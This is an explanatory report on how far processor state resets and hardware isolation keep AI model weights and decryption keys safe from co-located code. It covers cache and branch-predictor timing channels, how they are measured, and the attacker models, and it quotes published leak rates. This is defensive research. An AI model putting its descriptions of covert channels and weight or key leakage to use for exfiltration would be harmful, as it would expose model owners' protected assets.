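# How far hardware isolation protects model weights from co-located code after state resets

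## What processors remember between programs, and what a reset clears

Hardware isolation is the set of processor features that lets several programs share one machine without reading each other's data. Cloud computing depends on it because providers rent the same servers to many customers. Suppose a company runs a proprietary language model on such a server. The model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and anyone who copied them would have the model. Milliseconds or a day later, the provider gives the same processor to a second customer. The operating system prevents the second customer from reading the first customer's memory. But the second customer can still time its own code, whose speed depends partly on what the processor did before.

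Processors keep information internally to run faster, such as copies of recently used data and predictions of what a program will do next. Programs cannot read this microarchitectural state directly. A security domain is a program, virtual machine (VM) or tenant that must not learn another's secrets. A VM is a simulated computer that runs its own operating system on a share of a real one. Co-located code belongs to another security domain and runs on the same core, chip or server, at the same time or in turn. A state reset is any action meant to remove one domain's traces before another runs, from emptying a cache to cutting the power. Residual state is the microarchitectural state that still depends on the previous domain after a reset. How well isolation protects model weights depends on how much residual state remains and what an attacker can work out from it.

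### Where weights, keys and prompts sit

On disk or in cloud storage the weights can stay encrypted, and a thief who copies the files gets nothing useful without the key. Inference, the running of a trained model on a user's input, is different. The calculation needs the inputs and the weights in plain form, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still too slow for large models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company, and Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

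In that paper's reference design, a separate system called a key management service stores the decryption key and controls its use. When a protected program on the server requests the key, the service first checks the program's attestation, a signed hardware report of which software and firmware a protected machine runs. It then sends the key in a form that only this program can open. The program decrypts the weights and loads the model. Most of the arithmetic runs on a GPU or a similar accelerator, a chip that has its own memory and is separate from the server's main processor (the CPU).

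During a run, the weights are in GPU memory, and they may have passed through host memory, the CPU's main memory, on the way there. The key is in the protected program's memory. Prompts and answers travel between the CPU and GPU. Each chip also keeps the data it is working on in its caches and in its registers, the small slots that feed the arithmetic circuits.

Whether the CPU handles the unencrypted weights and the key depends on the design. In one design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, only the accelerator can use the key, and programs on the CPU merely forward encrypted data. In another, the CPU decrypts the parameters and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so a leak from the CPU could expose both the weights and the key. The key is a much smaller target. A key for AES, the standard cipher, has at most 256 bits, while the largest models have, by the paper's count, hundreds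 of billions to a few trillion parameters. The paper's threat model, which defines the attackers and attacks the protection should stop, assumes that the attacker fully controls the storage holding the encrypted weights. An attacker who also obtained the key could therefore decrypt the whole model.

### Why old work changes the speed of new work

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data or instructions. Each core, the part of a chip that runs a program, has its own level-one (L1) caches. Larger, slower caches follow, ending with a last-level cache that a chip's cores usually share. The translation lookaside buffer, or TLB, stores recent translations from the virtual addresses that programs use to the physical addresses of the memory chips. Branch predictors record which paths a program took at its branches and where its jumps led, so that the core can start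 early on the likely next instructions. Prefetchers detect patterns in past accesses and load data or instructions before the program needs them.

Caches and branch predictors save time when a program's next steps resemble its recent ones, but after a switch between domains they hold state left by the previous domain. If that domain filled the L1 cache, the next one has to fetch its own data again from further away, which can take hundreds of processor cycles instead of a few. Branch predictors trained by one program likewise mispredict in another, and each misprediction slows it down. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2016) treats any state that depends on past execution and affects later speed as a potential leak unless someone takes explicit steps to close it. *No Security Without Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and Heiser, 2018) points out that this dependence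 is the source of much of a processor's speed, and that removing it altogether would slow machines dramatically. The realistic aim is therefore to stop it from crossing between domains.

Timing of this kind mostly reveals which locations a victim accessed, and much less often the data it processed. An observer can infer from a slow access that some program used a certain part of the cache, but not the value stored there. A secret leaks this way only if it affects which addresses the victim accesses or which branches it takes, as in some encryption software.

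Transient execution, which is work that a processor starts on a guess and then discards, gave attackers a more direct route. This work can leave measurable traces even after it is discarded. An attacker can sometimes steer it towards data that their program has no right to read, then recover the values from the traces. AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) states that one such flaw may let an attacker infer any data in the L1 data cache, including data left by another guest VM.

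### Covert channels, side channels and contention

A timing channel carries information through how long operations take. In a covert channel, a sender inside the protected domain cooperates with the receiver. In the usual example, the sender is a Trojan, which is malicious code in a program that handles secrets but is not allowed to send them anywhere. The receiver is a spy, a second program with free access to the network. The Trojan encodes a message by varying how much of the cache it uses, and the spy decodes it by timing its own memory accesses. In a side channel, the victim leaks information without cooperating. Its memory accesses depend on its own work, so the spy has to fit its measurements to the victim's schedule and separate the signal from noise.

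Ge and colleagues measured covert channels in their 2016 study because the capacity of a covert channel is an upper bound for the side channel that uses the same mechanism. Channel capacity is the average number of bits a receiver can learn from each symbol sent, when the sender makes the best possible use of the channel. In the notation of information theory,

C = max I(X; Y),

where X is the state that the sender leaves behind, Y is the time that the receiver measures, and I(X; Y) is the number of bits that Y reveals about X. The maximum runs over every way of choosing X. A Trojan is free to pick the best one. A victim is stuck with the pattern that its own work produces, which is one of the candidates and so cannot exceed the maximum.

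If a spy can tell a predictor's two states apart without error, a Trojan that uses both equally often sends one bit per turn, or 100 bits a second at 100 turns a second. A victim that leaves the predictor in the same state nine times out of ten, independently from turn to turn, reveals about 0.47 bits per turn, and even those bits may have nothing to do with a secret. The side channel can leak no more than the covert channel's true capacity, so closing the covert channel closes the side channel too. However, a test with a crude sender may measure less than that capacity. Ge and colleagues deliberately chose simple encodings because they wanted to know whether channels existed and could be closed.

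Leaks also differ in whether the spy must run at the same time as the victim. A spy can read leftover state after the victim has stopped, because it gets the core next and finds the caches and predictors as the victim left them. Contention exists only while both programs run, when each slows the other by competing for the same memory bus, cache or circuits. A reset can address only leftover state, because it takes effect between one domain's turn and the next, and programs that run side by side do not take turns.

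A last-level cache can produce both kinds of leak, because its contents remain after the victim's turn ends and a spy on a neighbouring core can also probe it while the victim is still running. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) concludes that flushing cannot prevent attacks made while the victim is running. Simultaneous multithreading (SMT, which Intel sells as hyperthreading) lets the spy and the victim run as two threads on one core at the same time, sharing nearly everything in it.

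### From a cache flush to a power cycle

The smallest reset is a flush on a context switch, when the operating system switches a core from one program to another. The flush is meant to empty some of the core's own structures before the next program starts, and the command determines which ones. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *L1D Flushing*, Linux can flush the L1 data cache when a task leaves the core and a task from a different process follows. The feature is off by default, a program has to request it, and it works only on processors with a hardware flush. It does not protect against a program running at the same time on the core's other thread.

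Flushing branch predictors requires a separate command, the indirect branch predictor barrier. The Linux kernel's *x86/vmscape* change added one such barrier after the discovery that a guest VM could influence branch predictions in the part of the hypervisor (the software that runs the VMs on a server) that runs as an ordinary program. The kernel now issues the barrier after the processor leaves the guest and before that program resumes. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* describes the barrier as effective in all cases but notes that other mitigations may run faster. A statement that state was "flushed" therefore means little unless it specifies which structure was flushed and between which two domains.

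A guest reboot restarts the operating system inside a VM. It is meant to clear that system's software state, including running programs, open files, and the contents of the virtual processor's registers. The hypervisor keeps running and the physical core stays powered. A guest reboot does not by itself require the hypervisor to flush the core's caches or predictors.

When a customer stops a VM, it gives up its memory and its share of the processor, and it may start again on another server. The provider has to overwrite the memory before another tenant receives it. Here too the physical machine stays on, and other tenants keep using its caches. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that customers with VMs on AMD's Turin server processors need to install operating-system patches and stop and start their VMs to protect against three side-channel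 flaws. The most likely reason for the stop and start is that it puts the VM on a host with the protection in place, so the advice is not evidence that stopping a VM wipes the core.

A host reboot restarts the physical server, its hypervisor and every guest on it. It reloads the firmware and can load new microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor's internal operations. The hardware reset that normally accompanies a reboot invalidates the caches and the TLB. Main memory may keep its old contents until something overwrites them, because many reboots never cut its power.

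A power cycle clears caches, predictors and registers. Main memory loses its contents over a period of seconds, or longer when the chips are very cold. Attackers with physical access can exploit that delay in a cold boot attack, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic count among the risks to protected programs. Files on disk survive, including the encrypted weights. Once the power has been off long enough, no microarchitectural state is left, regardless of what any flush command covers. But a provider cannot power down a shared server each time it reassigns a core.

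In 2016, Ge and colleagues tested resets on a switch between domains and found at least one significant channel still open on every processor they studied. They did not test the four longer resets, and the expectations above for those are inferred from how the machines work. Flushing the CPU does not clear a GPU's memory and caches, which need separate treatment.

### Flushing against partitioning

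Flushing lets domains take turns using a structure and empties it between turns. Partitioning gives each domain its own part of the structure, so nothing needs to be emptied and domains don't compete for space. Partitioning works while programs run side by side, but only if the hardware can be divided.

The operating system can partition a large cache between domains by choosing which memory addresses each domain gets. In many caches, the physical address of a memory page determines which region of the cache can hold it, and each such region is called a colour. A cache of size S and associativity w (the number of places in which a given item may sit) has S/(wP) colours, where P is the page size. A 256 KiB cache with eight ways and 4 KiB pages therefore has eight colours. The system can give four to each of two domains, and neither will ever displace the other's data there. The L1 data caches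 of the Intel processors in the 2018 study hold 32 KiB in eight ways, so they have only one colour and cannot be divided this way. The core also looks up L1 caches, the TLB and branch predictors by virtual address, which the program controls and the operating system does not. Ge and colleagues therefore require flushing for state inside a core and partitioning for state that several cores share.

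Ge and colleagues found that flushing the entire cache hierarchy on an Intel processor from 2011 took up to 12 milliseconds, including the time to refill the caches afterwards. Clouds typically switch VMs 10 to 100 times a second, so at the faster rate the flush would take longer than a VM's 10-millisecond turn. Flushing the L1 data cache alone took about a microsecond at worst. They cite an average performance loss of 7 percent for a fixed partition of the last-level cache.

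Flushing the L1 data cache takes longer after a program that wrote a lot, because the cache has to write modified data back before it can drop it. The next program can notice the delay, unless every switch between programs is made to last as long as the slowest possible one. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) bases its formal model on partitioning what the system can partition, flushing the rest on a switch, and padding the switch to its worst-case time.

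Some hardware supports partitioning directly. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology assigns portions of the last-level cache, and NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into partitions, each with its own assigned compute and memory.

### What a confidential VM adds

Ordinary isolation leaves the hypervisor in control and depends on it being trustworthy. In a confidential virtual machine (VM), the hardware is meant to protect memory and registers even from the server's operator. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. The processor encrypts the VM's memory and blocks the hypervisor from accessing the contents. Attestation lets an outside party check what is running in the VM before sending it a key.

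The confidential VM still runs on ordinary cores with ordinary caches. Memory encryption protects data in the memory chips and on the way to them, but a core can compute only on unencrypted values. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say isolation hardware should protect against side channels, and they list cache attacks among the risks a user inherits from the hardware.

Leftover state can also harm a confidential VM when that VM uses state that another VM left behind. AMD's *Stale Translation Lookaside Buffer (TLB) Entry Vulnerability* describes a bug that let SEV-SNP guests reuse TLB entries from other virtual machines. An attacker with administrator rights on the server could use it to corrupt a guest's data. AMD has released firmware to mitigate the bug.

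### Three attackers

An ordinary co-tenant rents a VM on the same server and controls nothing beyond it. The victim does not cooperate, so this attacker has to rely on side channels and on being placed on the right machine by chance. Most operating-system defences address this case. The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* groups them by attacker and target: a program against the kernel or another program, a guest against the host or another guest, and one thread of a core against its sibling. Linux turns on the protections between programs by default, and those between guests where it can act as a hypervisor. Its default protection between sibling threads is partial, because stopping many of those attacks requires the administrator to turn off SMT, which reduces performance somewhat.

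That list omits attacks by a host on its guest. The attacker could be a dishonest employee of the provider or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. Either one decides when the victim runs, on which core, alongside what other code, and whether a flush happens at all. A reset performed by the hypervisor therefore does not protect against them, and only the hardware and its firmware can enforce one.

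Confidential VMs are designed to protect guests from a malicious host, but researchers have found attacks that such a host can use against them. *SKYFALL* shows how privileged software can recover data of SEV-SNP guests from residual cache state. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes a second attack, Mior, that also lets a rogue host change a guest's memory and forge attestation reports. Researchers have also shown that a malicious hypervisor could spy on SEV-SNP guests using cache monitoring features and the allocation features that partition the cache. AMD responded in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* that such techniques fall outside its published threat model.

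A compromised program inside the protected domain is in a much better position because it can already see the decrypted weights. It may arrive through a tampered build system or a third-party library, two risks that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. Attestation does not catch it if the malicious code was already in the approved software, because the report then matches what the key service is set to accept.

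This program needs a channel for sending data out and a receiver, which could be a co-tenant or the host. It doesn't need a slow timing channel if it can misuse an ordinary network connection. For that reason, Ge and colleagues set covert channels aside in their cloud scenario, where VMs can already communicate with the outside world. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the protected program may communicate only through one predefined connection to its host. The more strictly the designers control that connection, the more the capacity of the remaining covert channels matters.

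## How residual channels are detected and measured

Manufacturers publish little about their predictors and prefetchers, so researchers test resets by treating the processor as a black box. A sender puts the hardware into one of several states, the operating system applies the reset, and a receiver times its own work. If the receiver's times still depend on the state the sender chose, part of that state survived the reset.

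### Building a channel matrix

Ge and colleagues made their 2016 measurements on seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, which is small enough to add little noise. It also comes with a proof that programs cannot communicate through data the kernel stores, so any remaining channel had to be a timing channel. The sender and receiver took turns on one core, with SMT turned off.

In the L1 instruction cache test, the receiver first fills the cache by running its own code. When its turn ends, the sender picks a number and runs code that occupies that many cache sets (a set is the group of places where a given item can be stored), pushing out the receiver's code there. The operating system then applies the reset under test and switches back to the receiver, which runs its code again and records the total time. Without a reset, each set the sender used adds to this time because the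 receiver has to fetch code from further away. After a perfect reset, the time is the same whatever number the sender picked.

The sender's number is the input symbol x, and the receiver's time is the output symbol y. The sender works through a pseudo-random sequence of inputs, so that each one comes up many times, and the researchers count how often each time followed each input. These counts give the channel matrix. Its entries, p(y|x), are the probabilities of measuring the time y when the sender chose x. An invented branch predictor with two states and a slightly noisy receiver makes a small example:

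| Sender's choice | Receiver measures a short time | Receiver measures a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Branch taken | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Branch not taken | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the two rows were identical, the receiver's measurement would give no information about the input. Real matrices can have hundreds of inputs and thousands of possible times, so Ge and colleagues draw them as heat maps, with inputs on the horizontal axis, times on the vertical axis, and colour showing probability. A channel appears as a change of colour along a horizontal line.

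### Capacity and bandwidth

Shannon capacity reduces the matrix to one number. Written out in full, the maximum of I(X; Y) is

C = max over p(x) of Σₓ Σᵧ p(x) · p(y|x) · log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ].

p(x) is the share of turns in which the sender uses input x, and p(y|x) comes from the channel matrix. The overall probability of time y is p(y) = Σₓ p(x) · p(y|x). The logarithm is positive when input x makes time y more likely than usual, and zero when x makes no difference. The two sums average the logarithm over all combinations of input and time. The maximum is the value for the sender's best mix of inputs, and base 2 gives the result in bits.

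In the example, the sender transmits the most information by using both inputs equally often, so p(y) is 0.5 for either time. The capacity is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits per symbol. An error in one reading out of ten therefore reduces the capacity by nearly half, from the 1 bit per symbol of an error-free channel.

Bandwidth is the capacity multiplied by the number of symbols sent per second. If two programs alternate in time slices of T seconds, the sender runs in every other slice and can send 1/(2T) symbols a second. Only an ideal error-correcting code reaches the full capacity, so a leak time calculated this way is a best case for an attacker using that sender.

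### Telling a leak from chance

A finite sample nearly always yields an estimated capacity above zero, even if no channel exists. The times measured after input 12 will differ slightly by chance from those measured after input 13, and the formula counts this difference as information.

To find out how large this effect is, Ge and colleagues randomly reassign the measured times to the inputs. The shuffled data have the same spread of times as the real data but no connection to the sender. They repeat the shuffle 1,000 times, calculate the capacity each time, and call the largest result C₀. If the measured capacity C is larger than C₀, the probability of such a result without a channel is below 0.1 percent, and they conclude that a channel exists. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

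In their 2018 work on time protection, Ge and colleagues measured the mutual information for equally likely inputs instead, because an average is easier to estimate reliably than a maximum. They used 100 shuffles to calculate a 95 percent bound, M₀, and treated anything below about one millibit (a thousandth of a bit) as closed or negligible. M₀ is less strict than the largest of 1,000 shuffles, so in a large set of tests, a few closed channels will exceed it by chance.

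### The Cortex-A9 instruction cache

Ge and colleagues tested a chip with an ARM Cortex-A9 core and a 32 KiB L1 instruction cache of 256 sets. The sender could occupy any number of sets from 0 to 256, which gives 257 possible inputs, so a perfect receiver would learn log₂ 257, or about 8 bits, from each. With no countermeasure, they measured 4.0 bits. They attribute the gap to sampling error, which spreads out the times for any one input, and possibly to undocumented hardware behaviour.

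Ge and colleagues then had the operating system invalidate the caches on every switch. The heat map no longer showed an obvious pattern, but the average time still differed between small and large inputs. The measured capacity C was 0.70 bits and the largest capacity from shuffled data, C₀, was 0.38 bits, so chance was a very unlikely explanation. Subtracting C₀ from C, they estimate that the remaining channel carries at least 0.3 bits per symbol. The subtraction is a rule of thumb, because shuffling measures the sampling error of a channel with no leak, and the error may differ when there is a leak.

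Ge and colleagues give the bandwidth as at least 150 bits a second. This assumes 1-millisecond time slices, which give the sender 500 turns a second at 0.3 bits each. However, their list of test machines gives a 2-millisecond slice for this chip. If that is correct, the sender had 250 turns a second and the channel carried about 75 bits a second. The threat is much the same at either rate. They estimate that a typical RSA key would leak in under half a minute, and a 2,048-bit key would still take only 27 seconds at the lower rate. A 256-bit AES key, which could protect a file of model weights, would take between two and four seconds.

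With every available countermeasure turned on, the measured capacity was again about 0.3 bits above chance. The raw capacity was higher, at 1.0 bit compared with 0.70, because this run had only 909 samples per input, while the earlier one had 3,823. With fewer samples, chance alone reached 0.72 bits. Capacities from runs of different sizes therefore cannot be compared without their shuffled values.

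### Finding the cause

The capacity measures the size of a leak but doesn't locate it. On the Cortex-A9, the average times jumped when the sender's code reached 4 KiB. That is the size of a memory page, whereas the instruction cache repeats its layout every 8 KiB, so Ge and colleagues suspected the TLB. A channel remained even after they flushed the TLB along with everything else. The cause could still be hidden state in the core, or it could be in the memory chips outside it.

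Performance counters, which are processor registers that count internal events such as cache misses, helped to separate these explanations. For small inputs, the number of cycles the core spent waiting for instructions rose and fell with the receiver's times, so Ge and colleagues concluded that the channel comes at least partly from inside the core. On an Intel Sandy Bridge processor, instruction-cache misses increased as the receiver's time decreased, and the researchers suspected an undocumented instruction prefetcher that software cannot turn off.

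Intel's flush command might also have skipped the instruction cache, which rarely needs flushing because code seldom changes. The researchers therefore altered the code in memory before each flush, so that the processor could not keep its old copies. On two newer Intel processors, this did not close the channel either. It measured about 0.2 bits, compared with 0.03 and 0.06 bits when the data were shuffled.

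An on/off control repeats a measurement after changing a single component. On an Intel Haswell processor, Ge and colleagues found 50 millibits leaking through the L2 cache even though they had partitioned it. Disabling the data prefetcher reduced the measured leak to 6.4 millibits, of which chance could account for up to 4.1. The prefetcher therefore accounts for most of the leak, though probably not all. Such controls need careful interpretation because the components interact. For example, a test of the instruction cache also exercises the branch predictors.

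When a chip's design is public, researchers can also simulate its circuits to find out why a channel persists. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CVA6, an open-source processor core, in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022). When one channel kept returning after a flush, they simulated the circuit and found that the flush signal reached different components at different times. A component that had not yet been cleared could therefore pass information to one that had, which timing measurements alone would not have revealed.

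### Searching for unknown leaks

A hand-built sender tests a channel that somebody has already thought of. Relational testing automates the search by running the same program with different secrets and looking for hardware differences that a specification forbids. *Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a tool that does this on commercial processors.

The specification is a contract that lists what a processor may reveal, for example the addresses of a program's memory accesses. A processor complies if, for every program, every pair of inputs and every initial state of the hardware,

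Contract(Prog, Data) = Contract(Prog, Data′) implies Attack(Prog, Data, Ctx) = Attack(Prog, Data′, Ctx).

Prog is the program, and Data and Data′ are two sets of values for its memory and registers. Ctx is the microarchitectural state at the start. Contract is the list of observations that the specification allows, and Attack is what an attacker can measure, such as the cache lines that the program touched. If two runs have the same Contract observations, an attacker should not be able to tell them apart.

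Suppose a program reads from a table at position y only if y is below 10. With y = 20 in one run and y = 30 in another, the program should skip the read both times, so the runs are identical under a contract that exposes only the addresses of completed accesses. But a processor that mispredicts the branch starts the read anyway and touches a different cache line in each run. The measurements differ, and the tool reports a violation. This leak is Spectre V1, one of the first published transient-execution attacks.

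Revizor generates short random programs and random inputs. A software emulator of the processor produces the contract's observations for each input, and Revizor groups the inputs that have the same observations. It then runs these inputs on the real processor and compares the measurements within each group. Because it compares hardware measurements only with each other, and not with the contract's observations, it needs no model of the processor's interior.

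Revizor cannot set branch predictors directly, so it runs many inputs in a row and lets each one prepare the hardware for the next. Two inputs may then give different results because different inputs preceded them. Before reporting a violation, Revizor tests each input in the other's place in the sequence. It discards the difference if it disappears when both inputs run in the same place.

Oleksenko and colleagues tested two generations of Intel processors, Skylake and Coffee Lake, running each test for 24 hours or until the first violation. As expected, they found no violations in programs with only arithmetic instructions. When they added memory accesses and branches, their tool found Spectre V1 and V4. When they also allowed situations that the processor's microcode has to resolve, it found MDS, which leaks data from small internal buffers, and LVI-Null, in which the processor briefly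 computes with a wrong value. Finding these four leaks took less than two hours on average. The tool also found new variants of Spectre in which the duration of a division affected the cache.

### Testing the boundary between domains

The 2021 tool ran all its code inside the operating-system kernel, so it could not show whether a leak crossed from one security domain to another. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, extended it to programs that switch between a host, VMs, a kernel and ordinary processes. They split the data into the attacker's part A and the victim's part V, and require that

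if A₁ = A₂ and Contract(p, V₁) = Contract(p, V₂), then Measure(p, A₁, V₁, μ) = Measure(p, A₂, V₂, μ).

Here p is the code of both domains, μ is the initial hardware state, and Measure is what the attacker observes. Changing the victim's secrets must not change the attacker's measurements beyond what the contract permits.

Oleksenko and colleagues test processors against a contract that allows the attacker to learn which addresses the victim accessed and where its code jumped, because Linux does not flush the caches when it returns from the kernel to a program. They look only for leaks of the data itself, so a processor could pass their test even if it had the Cortex-A9's instruction-cache channel.

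Switching into and out of a VM also runs undocumented microcode, which makes the measurements noisy, so the tool repeats each measurement and compares two collections of results with Pearson's chi-squared test. For each possible result, the test divides the squared difference between the observed and expected counts by the expected count, which is the average of the two collections, and then adds up these values. The tool starts with 15 repetitions per input and goes up to 320 only if the difference persists.

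The campaign covered three Intel and three AMD processors and four boundaries: host to VM, VM to VM, kernel to process, and process to process. It ran almost 30 million programs over 88 machine-days. The tool found all six types of known leak that the set-up could produce, and gave two false alarms. It also found four new leaks:

| What leaked | Affected processors | What the attacker learns | AMD's response |
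|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of another VM | AMD Zen 4 | Any chosen bit that the victim's use has brought into the cache | Mitigations |
| Values stored by the kernel | AMD Zen 4 | Bits from roughly the last 32 stores | Mitigations |
| A timestamp register | All three Intel processors, AMD Zen 1 | Usually just the number of the CPU | No fix planned |
| A control register | AMD Zen 2 and Zen 4 | Configuration settings | No fix planned |

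The two leaks of memory and stored values are now called Transient Scheduler Attacks. The two register leaks are less of a threat to secrets, but they contradicted AMD's published statement that its processors did not have this kind of flaw. Intel had already documented the timestamp leak on its own chips.

The same method can test defences. Oleksenko and colleagues inserted each one before the switch to the attacker and ran the search again. Intel's recommended L1 data cache flush stopped both MDS and Foreshadow, an older attack on data in that cache. The command that writes back and invalidates the entire cache hierarchy, which Intel does not recommend for this purpose, stopped neither. The researchers also tested a Linux patch for a leak from AMD's division circuits and found that it did not work. The patch had nearly entered the main kernel before reviewers had it replaced.

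A newer use of these tools is to write the contract itself. *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts with an empty contract and uses Revizor, or a similar tool for ARM processors, to find a leak that the contract does not cover. The program then adds a clause describing that leak and resumes the search. Suppose a processor stores all registers that contain zero in one place. An attacker might then distinguish a copied 0 from a copied 1, but not a 1 from a 2. From these comparisons, the program derives a clause that lists writes of zero as a possible leak. On real x86 and ARM processors, it produced clauses for well-known leaks, such as those through the data cache. The finished contract covers all the leaks that the tests exposed, but not all the leaks that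 the processor has.

### From "no channel found" to "no channel"

Ge and colleagues state that sampled data can never prove the absence of a leak. The size of leak that a negative result can rule out depends first on the noise. In one test on CVA6, Wistoff and colleagues flushed the main caches, the TLBs and the branch predictors, then measured 137 millibits through the branch history table. The bound for chance was about 160 millibits, so the result counted as no evidence of a channel. With time slices of 1 millisecond, however, a real channel of 160 millibits could carry 80 bits a second, enough to leak an AES key in little more than three seconds. When they cleared additional components, they measured 161 millibits against a bound of 160, so the same table now counted as leaking. Reports of negative results should therefore give the smallest leak that the test could have detected.

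Undocumented state is harder to allow for. The flush on CVA6 left a channel of 10.7 millibits in the L1 data cache test, well above the bound of 1.6. Wistoff and colleagues traced this to components that few people would think to flush, including the pseudo-random number generator that decides which cache entry to replace. After they cleared those too, a larger channel appeared in some runs but not others, depending on the hardware's initial state, so a single run could have missed it. On a commercial processor, researchers may not know that such components exist.

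A weak encoding can also make a channel look smaller than it is. On an Intel Skylake processor with all countermeasures on, Ge and colleagues measured 0.18 bits through the instruction cache when the sender's and receiver's code occupied the same virtual addresses, and 1.2 bits when the addresses differed. Their senders also encoded only the number of cache sets in use, which limits a symbol to 8 bits on the Cortex-A9, with its 256 sets. Using each set for a separate bit would raise the theoretical maximum to 256 bits per symbol, although noise would keep the real figure far lower.

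Random search depends less on the researcher's imagination, but it also misses leaks. Revizor's 2021 version generated no loops and discarded results that appeared only once, some of which may have been real leaks. It also could not measure how much of the processor its programs had exercised. In 2025, Oleksenko and colleagues repeated each experiment that had found a violation ten times with new random programs, and missed the leak in 4 percent of the runs. That rate covers only leaks the tool had already found. Leaks that are harder to trigger would have a higher miss rate, which nobody can calculate. The 2025 tests also left out attacks in which one domain trains another's branch predictors.

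Finally, a result applies only to the processor and configuration tested. The x86 processors that Ge and colleagues tested in 2016 all came from Intel. Oleksenko and colleagues recorded additional violations on AMD's Zen 1, but AMD could not reproduce them on a chip with an equivalent design, microcode and operating system. Oleksenko and colleagues' tool supports ordinary VMs but not confidential ones, so its clean results provide little evidence about a model running under SEV-SNP or TDX. Testing more processors would narrow these gaps. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, Heiser and Klein (2019) instead propose a formal proof, which would hold only on hardware that meets its assumptions.

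## What remains after the operating system flushes a core

To separate two programs on one core, an operating system has to rely on the reset commands the manufacturer provides. In *Your Processor Leaks Information*, posted in 2016 and revised in 2017, Ge and colleagues applied every documented reset command to six processors, and all six still leaked. Intel and AMD have since added protections for branch predictors, but researchers were still finding ways around them in 2026.

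### Six processors and every documented flush

The processors date from 2012 to 2015 and include three Intel designs (Sandy Bridge, Haswell and Skylake) and three with Arm cores (Cortex-A9, A53 and A57). The set-up was the one described earlier for the Cortex-A9. The study covers only state inside the core and leaves out the memory bus, the memory chips, and any attack that needs both programs to run at once.

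On the Intel chips, the operating system could empty all the caches and the TLB and turn off the data prefetcher, but it had no command to clear the branch predictors. On the Arm chips, it had a command to invalidate branch predictions, and on the Cortex-A9 it could also turn prediction off. It could not clear or turn off the instruction prefetcher on either the Intel or the Arm chips. An operating system can also try to overwrite old state, for example by filling the data cache with its own data. Ge and colleagues avoided this method because it relies on undocumented details that may change with the next processor.

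They built a channel for each of five components: the two L1 caches, the TLB, and two parts of the branch predictor. The table gives some of the results in bits per symbol. C₀ is again the largest capacity from shuffled data.

| Component | Processor | No resets | All resets | C₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | Skylake | 3.3 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| L1 instruction cache | Sandy Bridge | 3.7 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
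| L1 instruction cache | Cortex-A57 | 6 | 2.8 | 0.34 |
| Branch target buffer | Haswell (64-bit) | 4.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Branch history | Skylake | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| Branch history | Cortex-A53 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Branch history | Cortex-A9 | 1.0 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| TLB | Skylake | 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Every channel Ge and colleagues measured stayed above its C₀, some only barely. They report that each processor had at least one channel of more than half a bit per symbol, enough for hundreds of bits a second. This is right for the Intel chips, where 1 bit per symbol and 500 turns a second give 500 bits a second, but it overstates the leakage on two of the Arm chips. The Cortex-A53's two largest remaining channels measured 0.5 bits per symbol, and its 3-millisecond time slices give the sender about 167 turns a second, so the faster channel carries about 80 bits a second. On the Cortex-A9,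 chance could account for most of the 1.0 bit left in the instruction cache test. These channels are still fast by the standards of high-security computing. The Orange Book, a US Defense Department evaluation standard from the 1980s, recommends auditing any channel above 0.1 bits a second.

### Instruction caches and branch targets

The instruction cache test showed a leak on all six processors. On Sandy Bridge, flushing the caches reduced the leak from 3.7 to 1.4 bits. Also flushing the TLB and turning off the data prefetcher reduced it to 0.85 bits. The largest remaining leak was on the Cortex-A57, where the instruction cache was the only component measured.

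Ge and colleagues suspected the instruction prefetcher on Sandy Bridge, and it may also be the cause on the Cortex-A53. On both chips, the receiver had more instruction-cache misses in its faster runs. A simple cache channel would produce the opposite pattern, because each miss slows the receiver down. Ge and colleagues could not confirm the cause on either chip because they had no documentation of the prefetchers.

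The branch target buffer stores where earlier jumps led. Ge and colleagues knew of no earlier covert channel that used it. Their sender ran a chain of between 3,072 and 5,120 jumps, and their receiver then timed its own chain of 4,096. Intel does not publish the buffer's size, so Ge and colleagues took 4,096 from an outside estimate for a related design. A sender designed for the buffer's real layout would probably work better.

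On 64-bit Haswell, 1.6 of the original 4.1 bits remained after all resets, and chance explains at most 0.5 of them. On Skylake, the measured capacity was 1.8 bits before the resets and 1.9 after, but shuffled data alone reached 1.2, so the result is harder to interpret. On the two Arm chips tested this way, the operating system could invalidate branch predictions, and the channel fell to 0.15 bits or less. The contrast suggests that the leak remains on Intel mainly because those chips lack a command to do this, although the chips differ in many other ways.

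### Branch history and the TLB

Branch history is the processor's record of which way recent branches went. In the test, the sender either takes or does not take a single branch, so the channel can carry at most 1 bit. On Skylake, the receiver's typical times for the two cases were 32 and 42 cycles without resets, and 32 and 52 cycles with all resets applied, so the resets made the cases easier to tell apart. None of Intel's commands applied to branch history, so the channel still carried the full 1.0 bit.

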